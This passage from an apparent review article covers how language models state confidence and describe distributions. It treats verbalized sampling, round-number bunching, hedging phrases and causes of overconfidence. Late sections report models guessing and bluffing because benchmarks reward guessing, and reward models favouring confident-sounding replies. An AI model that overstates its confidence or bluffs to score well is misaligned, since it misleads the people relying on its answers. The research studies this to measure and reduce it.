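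On the Pew questions, Verbalized Sampling had a distance of 0.23, half that of the pooled personas. Jang and colleagues got 0.22 with their own request for a distribution, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Verbalized Sampling's advantage in variety is less clear when the alternative is a prompt that simply asks for all the answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two. With up to 100 answers per question on a set of simple questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 92.4% coverage with the plain request and 89.3% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For GPT-4o, asking for probabilities as well lowered coverage from 92.8% to 87.2%. Most of the gain in variety therefore seems to come from writing several answers in one reply. The probabilities are still needed to imitate how often people give each answer.

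Asking a model for a distribution sometimes improves calibration and sometimes worsens it. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which models divided a probability of 1 among several candidate answers. This lowered both the Brier score and ECE on several datasets, with larger gains for smaller models. But on OlympiadBench, a set of hard maths problems, Qwen3-4B did worse on both measures than it did with ordinary stated confidence.

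### How far to trust a described distribution

A model can describe a distribution consistently but incorrectly. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open-weight models to spread probability over 300 US airports as destinations for a traveller of a given age and education, flying from a given airport. For Llama-3.3-70B, the set of airports that received any probability grew little after three to six repetitions, and the most probable destinations settled quickly. The low temperature of 0.2 probably contributed to this consistency, though the pattern also held at other settings.

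Different models gave very different distributions. Huang and colleagues compared pairs of distributions using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint and is zero if they are identical. Between Llama models of different sizes, the divergence was 0.36 to 0.50, and two sizes agreed on the five most likely destinations in less than 13% of cases. Changing the traveller or the context in the prompt had a smaller effect on a model's distribution, with divergences of 0.13 to 0.33.

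The study didn't compare the models with travel records, so it can't show which is closest to the truth, but they disagree too much to all be accurate. This limits what we can conclude from the survey results. Pew's polls concern a country and topics that training data cover heavily, and the descriptions were still off by 0.22. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no way to check a description in advance for a population that nobody has surveyed.

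### Models that vary too much

Some models vary more than people do. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures variety by collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, and divides the model's figure by the human one:

$$R = \frac{\sum_a q(a)^2}{\sum_a p(a)^2}$$

Here $q$ is the model's distribution over answers and $p$ is the human one. If people split 70/30, two people chosen at random agree 58% of the time, so a model that always gives the same answer has an $R$ of 1.72. An $R$ below 1 means the model's answers are too varied.

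On three large opinion surveys, three of four small instruction-tuned models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to 1. For programming problems, the measure was how similar two programs were in structure. Both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than humans did, while both Gemma models wrote less varied ones. The four models' median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. So whether a model is too uniform depends on the task as well as the model.

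The right amount of variety doesn't guarantee the right answers, since a 30/70 split has the same collision probability as a 70/30 split. Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on the surveys was very close to 1, yet its median distance from the human distribution was at least 0.32 on each of them. Fine-tuning on human answers improved both measures for all four models. After about 3,000 examples, every median ratio on the surveys was within 10% of 1, and with all the data the median distances fell to between 0.06 and 0.11. Fine-tuning on fewer examples could make the ratio worse, as on one survey where Qwen3.5-2B's first rose to 2.2.

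### When the other views become hard to reach

Asking a model to describe a distribution or list answers works because a suitable prompt can still draw out answers that a plain request would not. One-sided training can also weaken the model's ability to give those answers when prompted. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. Each question described an everyday decision and had one answer for each side. At intervals during training, the researchers tested which side the model chose by default, whether it would follow an instruction to answer from either side, and whether it could tell which answer expressed which view.

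With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions early in the first pass through the data. As training continued, they became less able to follow the opposite instruction, until they gave the trained answer whichever side the prompt asked for. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning had the same effect, which was stronger when the penalty for diverging from the original model was weaker.

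Only a small share of the failures were cases where the model recognised the opposing answer but did not give it. Recognition fell at about the same rate as the ability to follow instructions. One-sided training damaged both description and sampling, whereas in the coin and survey examples the description stayed good while the sampling failed.

The loss was easy to reverse. When Dierking and colleagues trained the final Llama models only to recognise which answer matched which view, both recognition and instruction-following rose from near zero to over 90% after a few updates, while the default answers stayed mostly the same. This fast recovery suggests that the earlier training had left much of the underlying information in place. But the recognition prompts closely resembled the instructions, so some of the improvement may be transfer between similar tasks. The size of the loss is also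 weak evidence of what happens in commercial assistants, whose training combines many aims.

Dierking and colleagues propose a way to stop the default from collapsing as well. A developer chooses a target share $q(s)$ for each view $s$, and training adds a penalty for departing from those shares. If ordinary reward training would give the view a share of $p(s)$, the new optimum is

$$p^*(s) \propto p(s)^{1-\alpha}\, q(s)^{\alpha}$$

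where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and increases with the penalty. If reward training would produce a 99/1 split, the target is even and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the result is about 91/9. In a preliminary test with two settings, the method moved a model's mix of views on one disagreement closer to the target while reward training pushed it to one side of another.

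## Why stated confidence takes few distinct values

The model assigns a probability to each possible confidence number, and the decoder picks one number from that distribution. Stated confidence may take few distinct values because the decoder often picks the same number from different distributions. The distributions themselves may also favour a few round numbers, whatever the question.

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) was an early report of the bunching. On school maths problems, most of the confidence reports were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it reported 100% confidence on every problem and got 93.6% of them right. Its ECE was low, at 0.064, but its confidence reports could not distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones. Xiong and colleagues suggested that models imitate the way people talk about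 confidence.

### The same numbers for easy and hard questions

Dai and Wang ran an experiment on the confidence scale itself. Six models answered 1,000 MMLU exam questions, 1,319 GSM8K maths problems and 817 TruthfulQA questions. After each answer, they gave their confidence as a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty). The decoder always took the most likely token.

| Model | Most common report | Share of reports | Accuracy at that report | Share of top three | Values used |
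|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 85.3% | 21 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 78.2% | 28 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 81.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 88.6% | 19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 90.3% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 92.1% | 17 |

These are averages over the three datasets, and single datasets can differ a little. On MMLU alone, LLaMA-4-Maverick used 30 values.

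The results for separate datasets are better evidence than the averages that models write certain numbers out of habit. If a model's stated confidence reflected how likely each answer was to be right, the model should use its top value less often on harder questions. GPT-5.2 got 85% of the MMLU questions right and 74% of the TruthfulQA questions, yet it wrote 95 slightly more often on TruthfulQA (42.4% of reports, compared with 40.8%). Its answers marked 95 were 89% accurate on MMLU and 81% accurate on TruthfulQA. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote 100 more often on TruthfulQA than on MMLU, although its accuracy was 12 points lower.

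Within a dataset, though, the stated confidence values do reflect some self-assessment. AUROCs averaged between 0.74 and 0.88, so answers given the less common values tend to be wrong more often.

The paper reports that GPT-5.2 scored only 78% on GSM8K, far below the 93.6% that Xiong and colleagues recorded for the much older GPT-4. A fault in the prompt format or the grading may have lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy. That would make the model look more overconfident than it is, but it would not change which confidence values the model stated.

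The entropy figures are harder to explain because they are too low for the shares in the same table. Gemini's most common value accounts for 68.4% of its reports, and its top three account for 92.1%. The lowest-entropy distribution with those shares puts 15.8% on the second value and 7.9% on each of two others, which gives 1.37 bits, but the paper reports 0.95. For GPT-5.2, the minimum is 1.85 bits, and the paper reports 1.42. The reported entropies for the other four models are also below the minimum their shares allow.

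Pooling the datasets does not explain the discrepancy, because GPT-5.2's entropy on MMLU alone (1.48 bits) is also below the minimum of 1.90. If the figures were in nats, most of them would be possible or nearly possible, but those for the two Qwen models would still be too low. The shares and the counts of values are therefore more reliable measures of the bunching than the entropies.

### What happens when the scale changes

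If a model assesses its answer and then reports its confidence on a scale, the number it writes should change when the scale does. At 95% confidence, it should write 95 out of 100 or 19 out of 20. If the model instead writes certain numbers out of habit, it will keep writing them even when they mean something else on the new scale. Dai and Wang changed the scale in several ways to distinguish between these two possibilities.

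They first varied the number of steps, with scales from 0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and added Llama-3-8B as a seventh model. Their main measure was the ratio of meta-$d'$ to $d'$, which averaged 0.70, 0.77, 0.82, 0.77 and 0.76 on the five scales, in that order. Every model did best on the scale from 0 to 20, and accuracy hardly changed between scales. In smaller tests, the advantage of this scale over 0–100 was the same at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 1, and when the prompt reversed the meaning of the endpoints.

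The advantage may come partly from the paper's non-standard formula for meta-$d'$, which splits the reports into high and low at a fixed threshold and is sensitive to the share that count as high. With a threshold of 0.9, "high" means 91 or more on the 0–100 scale, 19 or 20 on the 0–20 scale, and only the top value on the scales that end at 5 and 10. Changing the scale therefore changes the effective cutoff as well as the reports. AUROC has no such threshold, but the paper gives it only for the 0–100 scale. ECE was also lowest on the 0–20 scale, but ECE does not measure compression.

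Merdjanovska and colleagues compared confidence scales of 0–9 and 0–100 on four classification tasks and found little difference in the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. Qwen3-32B scored 0.716 with 0–9 and 0.713 with 0–100, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.773 and 0.771. On film reviews, most of Qwen's reports on the 0–9 scale were 8 or 9. These results are consistent with Dai and Wang, whose own averages for 0–10 and 0–100 are nearly equal, but they don't independently support Dai and Wang's recommendation of 0–20.

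On the 0–20 scale, 61.3% of GPT-5.2's confidence reports on MMLU were multiples of five, although only five of the 21 possible values are. If the model had converted its usual reports of 95 and 90 from a 0–100 scale, it would have written 19 and 18, which are not multiples of five. It seems to have chosen 15 and 20 out of a habit of using round numbers.

Raising the bottom of the scale to 20 made no significant difference, but raising it to 60 lowered the ratio for every model (from 0.92 to 0.69 for GPT-5.2). The threshold again explains some of this drop. On a scale from 60 to 100, a report of 95 is 0.875 of the way up, so it now counts as low confidence.

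The width of the reports does not depend on that threshold. On the ordinary scale, the middle 90% of GPT-5.2's reports spanned 12.4 points. On the scale from 60 to 100, they spanned about three points, or 7.2% of the range. They would have filled 31% of that range if the model had kept writing the same numbers, and 12.4% if it had converted them correctly. The model did neither, and its reports clustered near the top of the scale.

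Scales with unusual endpoints give the clearest evidence of a preference for round numbers. On a scale from 0 to 73, the number 70 represents 96% confidence, which is not a round level. Yet 76.8% of GPT-5.2's reports on this scale were multiples of five, compared with 94.2% on the ordinary scale and the 20% expected by chance. Results for the ranges 14–86 and 7–79 were almost the same.

On a scale from 3 to 38, between 8.6% and 21.2% of reports, depending on the model, fell outside the range under any reading of the instructions. Even so, 58% to 68% of reports were multiples of five. When the scale ended at 97 instead of 100, the ratio fell by 0.02 for every model. Dai and Wang take this drop as a sign that 100 is an especially strong anchor, but such a small difference is weak evidence.

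Dai and Wang attribute models' preference for round confidence values to how often round numbers appear in pretraining text. For two open models, they examined the token probabilities just before the model wrote its confidence. On the 0–100 scale, multiples of five had 92.4% of the probability among the leading tokens in LLaMA-4-Maverick and 94.1% in Qwen3-235B. On the 0–20 scale, the figures were 67.3% and 69.8%. The preference is therefore present in the token probabilities before the decoder selects a token. Its origin in pretraining text remains untested, because Dai and Wang did not count numbers in the training text or test base models.

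### How the most likely number hides a difference

A model's probabilities can carry a useful signal even when most of the probability is on round numbers, because it can shift from one round number to another. Suppose a model has these probabilities of writing each number after answering each of two questions.

| Question | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 88 |
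| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 75 |

The weighted mean is the sum of each number times its probability. For question B, that is 36 + 21 + 18 = 75, which is 13 points lower than for question A. But 90 is still the most likely single number, so a decoder that takes the most likely token writes 90 for both questions, even though numbers below 90 have a combined probability of more than half on question B.

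With this kind of decoder, the written number changes only when another number becomes the most probable, so it can stay the same despite large shifts in the probabilities. The decoder can also exaggerate small differences. If the probability of 90 on question B fell to 0.28, with 0.36 on each of the other two numbers, the written number would drop by 20 or 30 points, although the mean would fall by only 3.

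Sampling the number at a temperature of 1 would sometimes reveal the difference, but a single sample is noisy. It would be 90 two times out of five on question B, and 80 one time out of five on question A. The average of many samples approaches the weighted mean, but requires many calls to the model.

Anyone with access to the logits can compute the mean directly. *ConfTuner* (2025), which describes a training method for stated confidence, applies the softmax only to the logits of the tokens for the numbers 0 to 100. If $q_i$ is the resulting probability of the number $i$, the mean is $\sum_i i\,q_i$. This requires a tokenizer with a single token for each number, but many tokenizers split 95 into a "9" and a "5".

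### Weighting the digits

The digit-weighting formula of Merdjanovska and colleagues handles that case by averaging over the tens and units digits separately. They tested its practical value with the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC), the accuracy of the answers a user keeps, averaged over rejection rates from 0 to 100%.

In the earlier example of 100 questions, the model gets 45 of the easy 50 right and 15 of the hard 50. If it reports 0.9 for the easy half and 0.3 for the hard half, a user can keep all the answers, which are 60% accurate, or only the easy half, which are 90% accurate. The area under the curve, drawn in steps, is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. If the model gives every answer the same confidence, the area is 0.60.

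Averaged over the four tasks, Qwen3-32B's written numbers had an AUARC of 0.713, and the weighted numbers had an AUARC of 0.736. Random confidence scored 0.652, so weighting raised the advantage over chance from 6.1 points to 8.4. Averaging four sampled reports scored 0.734, slightly below weighting, and used about four times as many tokens.

Part of the gain comes from having more places to set a cut-off. A curve drawn in steps penalises ties, and the written numbers are often tied because 92% of them fall on five values. AUROC, which gives half credit for ties, barely rose. The weighted numbers also ranked the answers in much the same order as the written ones (average rank correlation 0.89). ECE hardly moved (0.235 to 0.234), so weighting spreads the reports out but does not correct their general level. The next section discusses why that level is so high.

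The formula is an approximation because the two digits depend on each other. Suppose a model is evenly split between 95 and 80 and happens to write 95. The tens digits contribute 85 on average. But the service returns probabilities only for the units digit that follows the "9", which is certain to be 5, so the formula gives 90, while the true mean is 87.5. Merdjanovska and colleagues point out that the error in the units digit can never be large compared with the tens.

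A more serious flaw is that the formula does not account for 100. If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, 100 begins with a "1", which the formula counts as ten. This did not matter on the film reviews, where Qwen3-32B never stated a confidence above 98, but it would ruin the results for a model that writes 100 most of the time.

Weighting is also impossible when the service does not provide token probabilities, as was the case for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in these experiments. Five values made up 96% of that model's confidence reports. Turning on its reasoning mode lowered this only to 90%, so the bunching also occurs when the model reasons before answering.

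### Hedging phrases as a scale

People often want confidence in words, and a set of phrases is also a scale. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used a prompt with ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the range. GPT-5.2's usual 95 and Gemini's usual 100 would both become "Almost certain", which covers 0.9 to 1.0.

When models choose their own phrases to express confidence, the level each phrase represents is not obvious. A model might use "perhaps" for a higher confidence than people do, but the word would still be informative if the model always used it for the same level. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tests for this consistency, a weaker requirement than matching human usage, across 13 models and 11 datasets.

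They took the confidence of a sentence to be the share of further sampled responses that do not contradict it. The confidence of a phrase $E$ is the average over the $S$ sentences in which it appears:

$$\text{conf}(E) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s \text{ contains } E} \text{conf}(s)$$

If a model uses "probably" in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the phrase has a confidence of 0.8. Sentences without a hedge count as using a separate phrase.

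On new questions from the same dataset, a phrase's average confidence differed from the confidence of the individual sentences by 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On other datasets, the difference was 0.12 to 0.29. For GPT-5, it more than doubled, from 0.11 to 0.26. A phrase's meaning is therefore fairly stable within one kind of task but shifts between tasks.

A model's phrases can have low error and still be uninformative. If nearly all of a model's sentences have a confidence near 0.9, any phrase will have an average near 0.9, and that average will predict the confidence of new sentences well. The two models with the lowest errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, were also the two whose phrases differed least from one another.

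Liu and Cohan measured how much confidence differs between phrases by dividing the standard deviation of the phrases' confidences by their mean. The paper's text gives a range of 0.17 to 0.29 for this ratio, but its table includes values as low as 0.08. If the phrases' mean confidence is 0.8, a ratio of 0.08 means a standard deviation of about 0.06, so a phrase that sounds doubtful and one that sounds sure may be only a few percentage points apart. Larger models within a family used phrases more consistently, but the confidences of different phrases were usually closer together.

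Liu and Cohan argue that this isn't due to a lack of variation in the underlying confidence, since sentence confidences generally ranged from 0 to 1. But confidences can span that range and still be very unevenly distributed. If repeated answers nearly always agree, most sentences will have a confidence near 1, and the averages will be close together however well the model chooses its words. Post-training often makes answers agree more, so some of the compression may come from how confidence is measured.

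For some models, hedging works mainly as a scale with two values, hedged and not hedged. The rankings of phrases on different datasets had a correlation of at least 0.68 for most models, but much of this agreement came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. Without the "no hedge" case, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It stayed at about 0.78 for the small Qwen3-1.7B.

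Phrases, like numbers, mean different things on different datasets. For several models, the confidence behind a phrase correlated with accuracy on the dataset, with correlations above 0.6. A model's "probably" therefore tends to mark less certain claims on harder tasks. Similarly, GPT-5.2's answers with a stated confidence of 95 were less accurate on TruthfulQA than on MMLU. A reader who learns what a phrase means in one setting will misread it in another.

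Liu and Cohan told four models that they were good at sensing their own uncertainty. Earlier work had found that this prompt improved hedging by human standards, but it reduced the differences between confidence phrases in all four models.

### Scores for faithful hedging

Other studies compare a model's wording with its confidence by human standards. A judge model rates how decisive a sentence sounds, from 0 to 1, and the score for the sentence is

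$$F = 1 - \lvert D - C \rvert$$

where $D$ is the decisiveness and $C$ the confidence. The usual summary, cMFG, averages $F$ evenly over all levels of confidence. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a cMFG of 0.5 corresponds to wording that is independent of confidence, and current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

The 0.5 baseline is right for a model that always sounds certain, because with $D = 1$ the score equals $C$, which averages 0.5 over its whole range. The baseline is too low for a model that hedges everything to the same middling degree. With $D = 0.5$, the average distance from $C$ is 0.25, so the model scores 0.75, which is higher than the typical current model's score even though its wording is completely compressed.

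*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) fine-tuned models to hedge more when their answers agree less, and reports scores of 0.76 to 0.80. These scores are well above those of ordinary models, but only slightly above what uniform hedging could achieve. A correlation between $D$ and $C$ would show more directly whether the wording changes with confidence.

### Hedging in reasoning models

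Reasoning models often write "wait" and "maybe", but the confidence they express can still change much less than their accuracy. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, an ICML study, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) rated the decisiveness of each reasoning step. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got 63% of olympiad maths problems right and 6% of the questions on HLE, a very hard expert exam, but its average decisiveness fell only from 0.83 to 0.68. For QwQ-32B, accuracy fell from 87% to 11% and decisiveness from 0.75 to 0.55. Decisiveness should fall less than accuracy because many steps in a solution are routine even when the final answer is wrong, but a reader would get little warning of the change in reliability.

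To see how reasoning training affects the wording, Gani and colleagues compared two instruction-tuned models with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on long reasoning examples. The table gives the results on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. The token measure reflects how sharply the model's probabilities favour a few next tokens. The recurrent measure combines token probabilities with information from hidden states and carries confidence from one step to the next.

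| Model | Decisiveness | Token measure | Recurrent measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| The same after reasoning training | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| The same after reasoning training | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Both models' answers sounded much less sure after the training, while most of the confidence measures stayed level or rose. Gani and colleagues conclude that the training adds cautious wording without a matching loss of confidence. That fits the Llama results well. For Qwen, the token measure fell by 0.09, but decisiveness fell by 0.38. The training moved the wording to a lower part of the scale, as a different prompt might move a model's usual stated confidence from 95 to 60. Such a shift does not by itself make the wording more informative.

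How closely the wording tracks confidence from case to case depends heavily on how confidence is measured. Across whole reasoning traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the token measure and 0.10 with a sampling measure, the share of ten fresh continuations consistent with the original step. The token measure is the most directly tied to the wording, and a phrase such as "wait, maybe" probably makes the next word harder to predict than a line of algebra does. Some of the higher correlation may therefore reflect the hedging words themselves rather than any separate estimate of whether the step is right.

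## Why stated confidence runs high

Stated confidence that is too high also tends to become too uniform, because the scale stops at 100. A report of 60 can rise by 40 points but a report of 95 by only five, so anything that raises all the reports will eventually shrink the differences between them.

In the earlier example, the model has accurate internal estimates of 30%, 60% and 90% for three groups of ten questions. Suppose a bias multiplies its estimated odds of being right by 20 before it writes its confidence, rounded to the nearest multiple of five. For the middle group, the odds rise from 1.5 to 30, or about 97%, and the model writes 95.

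| Odds multiplied by | Reports for the three groups | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 60, 90 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 90, 95, 100 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 95, 100, 100 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| 150 | 100, 100, 100 | 0.40 | 0.5 |

At a factor of 20, relabelling could still correct the reported confidences. Raising the factor from 20 to 150 adds only 0.05 to the ECE but removes all the resolution.

Some of the excess confidence is present before post-training. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They showed the models the four options of each MMLU question one at a time and asked for a percentage confidence in each. Three-quarters of the options are wrong, so a model that always wrote 100% would have an ECE of 0.75, and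 one that always wrote 0% would have an ECE of 0.25. The base models averaged 0.39 and the instruction-tuned models 0.61.

When the same base models chose a letter, their token probabilities had ECEs of only 0.04 to 0.10. So a base model can assign sensible probabilities to the answers and still write percentages that are far too high. Post-training makes the percentages worse, and there are several explanations of how.

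### Reward models that prefer confident replies

If the reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback scores confident-sounding responses higher, training will raise the assistant's stated confidence whether or not its answers improve. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models for this preference in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, using RewardBench, a dataset of response pairs with one response labeled better (chosen) and the other worse (rejected).

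In one test of reward models, researchers added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of each response, with a random score of 7 to 10 for high confidence and 0 to 3 for low. They then compared how the reward models rated two copies of each response, one with a high score and one with a low score. The models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even for rejected responses. Since the copies were otherwise identical, quality can't explain the preference. When the rejected response had the high score and the chosen one had the low score, the reward models picked the rejected response much more often than they did without scores.

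The models tested included an ordinary reward model and an assistant trained with direct preference optimisation, whose probabilities, compared with those of its reference model, imply a reward for any response. Both favoured responses with high stated confidence. Preference datasets rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so neither model was trained on many. The models may have treated "Confidence: 9" as a quality rating rather than a claim about correctness.

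Leng and colleagues then corrected the reward model and repeated the training, which makes this the most direct test of any of the proposed causes. Their method, PPO-M, is named after proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It first fine-tunes the reward model $R$ on chosen responses $y_c$ and rejected responses $y_r$, each with a high score $h$ and a low score $l$. The loss for one pair is

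$$-\log \sigma\big(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\big)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The first term is small if the reward model prefers high confidence on chosen responses, and the second if it prefers low confidence on rejected ones. For example, a reward model that scores a rejected response 2 with high confidence and 1 with low confidence has a loss of 1.31 on the second term. Swapping the scores lowers the loss to 0.31. Nobody has to mark answers as right or wrong, since the chosen and rejected labels stand in for correctness.

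The table compares two versions of Llama3-8B trained on the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score. The versions differ only in the reward model used to train them. Both answered without writing out their reasoning.

| Dataset | ECE, original reward model | ECE, corrected | AUROC, original | AUROC, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.500 | 0.570 |
| SciQ | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.505 | 0.612 |
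| CommonsenseQA | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.511 | 0.557 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.525 | 0.581 |
| Object counting | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.500 | 0.523 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.498 | 0.493 |

With the original reward model, the assistant's results resembled the bottom row of the constructed example. If stated confidence is too high in every bin, accuracy plus ECE equals average stated confidence. On these six datasets the sum was between 0.99 and 1, so the assistant must have given nearly every answer the top score, and its AUROCs were close to 0.5. Training against a reward model that favors high confidence can therefore both raise stated confidence and eliminate its spread.

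The corrected reward model lowered ECE on all six datasets, but it mostly preserved resolution rather than improving it. Its average AUROC was 0.556, compared with 0.506 for the original reward model and 0.551 for the supervised model from which both versions started. For Mistral-7B on SciQ, the correction reduced ECE from 0.112 to 0.011 but also lowered AUROC from 0.544 to 0.509, so the confidence reports were of almost no use for finding errors despite being almost perfectly calibrated.

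The form of the loss may explain why the correction improves resolution so little. If a response has a probability $p$ of being of the chosen kind, the expected loss is lowest when $\sigma(R(y,h)-R(y,l)) = p$. The reward model will then score high confidence above low confidence whenever $p$ is above one half, but the loss does not train it to score a confidence of 7 above 10 for an answer that is only fairly likely to be right.

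A second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores. If $\hat r$ is the reward for the response without its confidence line, $\Delta$ a running average of such rewards and $s$ the stated confidence between 0 and 1, the new reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5)$$

For a response that scores 1 above average, full confidence adds 1 and zero confidence subtracts 1. The formula is linear in $s$, so the best report is always one of the two extremes. For Llama3-8B answering directly, PPO-C had the lowest average ECE of all the versions (0.334) and a lower average AUROC than PPO-M (0.542). (Rewards for which the best report is the true probability belong to a later section.)

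It is less certain that reward models are the main reason ordinary assistants state high confidence. On CommonsenseQA, released models trained with PPO or direct preference optimisation reported confidence at the top of the scale more often than the same models did before that training. But when Leng and colleagues ran standard PPO themselves, without any prompts that asked for confidence, the results were mixed. They say calibration got worse, but in their figures ECE fell after training in 9 of 12 comparisons for Llama3-8B. For Mistral-7B answering directly, ECE rose on five of six datasets, by at most 0.017.

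Much of Llama's improvement in calibration came from better answers. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.76, while average stated confidence, estimated from accuracy plus ECE, went from 0.93 to 0.94. The supervised model's confidence was already high, and standard training hardly changed it. The experiment shows that a biased reward model can push stated confidence to the maximum when training elicits it, but not how much of the usual level comes from that bias.

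### Grading that rewards a guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation based on how developers grade models. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores better whenever $p$ is above zero.

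Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first abstains when it doesn't know and scores 60. The second always guesses, gets 30 answers wrong, and scores 70. A developer who chooses the model with the higher accuracy will pick the one that guesses.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If an error costs $L$ points, guessing has an expected score of $p - (1-p)L$, which is positive only when

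$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.75 for a penalty of 3, and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. With a penalty of 1, the cautious model in the example still scores 60 points, while the bluffing model drops to 40.

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit is minimal. They also tested how a method that reduces errors affects accuracy scores. The model answers a question twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. The table gives the results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty of 1.

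| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered accuracy in all four models, so they would score worse on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy. Accuracy can also favor the more error-prone of two released models. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every SimpleQA question and gets more than three-quarters of them wrong, yet its accuracy is slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstains often. When the prompt told both models that only right answers counted and that they should guess, GPT-5-mini scored higher.

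Kalai and colleagues propose putting the scoring rule in the question. A model can then choose whether to answer based on the penalty for an error, and its choices show how sure it is without a stated number. All four models in the table abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, their scores without the check were negative, so they would have done better by never answering. These negative scores mean that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9, although they should have answered only when they were more than 75% or 90% sure, respectively.

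Arithmetic is enough to establish that there is an incentive to guess, but not that the incentive affects training. Neither paper trained a model under a different grading rule. The argument is that developers use scores to make many decisions, including which data and methods to use, so a bias in the scores will end up in the models. This is plausible, and the evidence for it is the match between what benchmarks reward and what models do.

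*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a test by adding a reward for saying "I don't know" to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. On a set of maths problems, moderate rewards significantly reduced the number of wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Changing the reward for abstaining therefore changes how often a model guesses.

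Learning to guess does not by itself explain high stated confidence. Under right-or-wrong grading, a wrong answer scores zero whether the model adds "95% sure" or "20% sure", so grading can affect the stated number only indirectly. A model that learns to give specific answers in an assured tone when it is unsure may also state high confidence when asked for a number. None of these experiments tested whether this happens.

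### Higher confidence in its own answers

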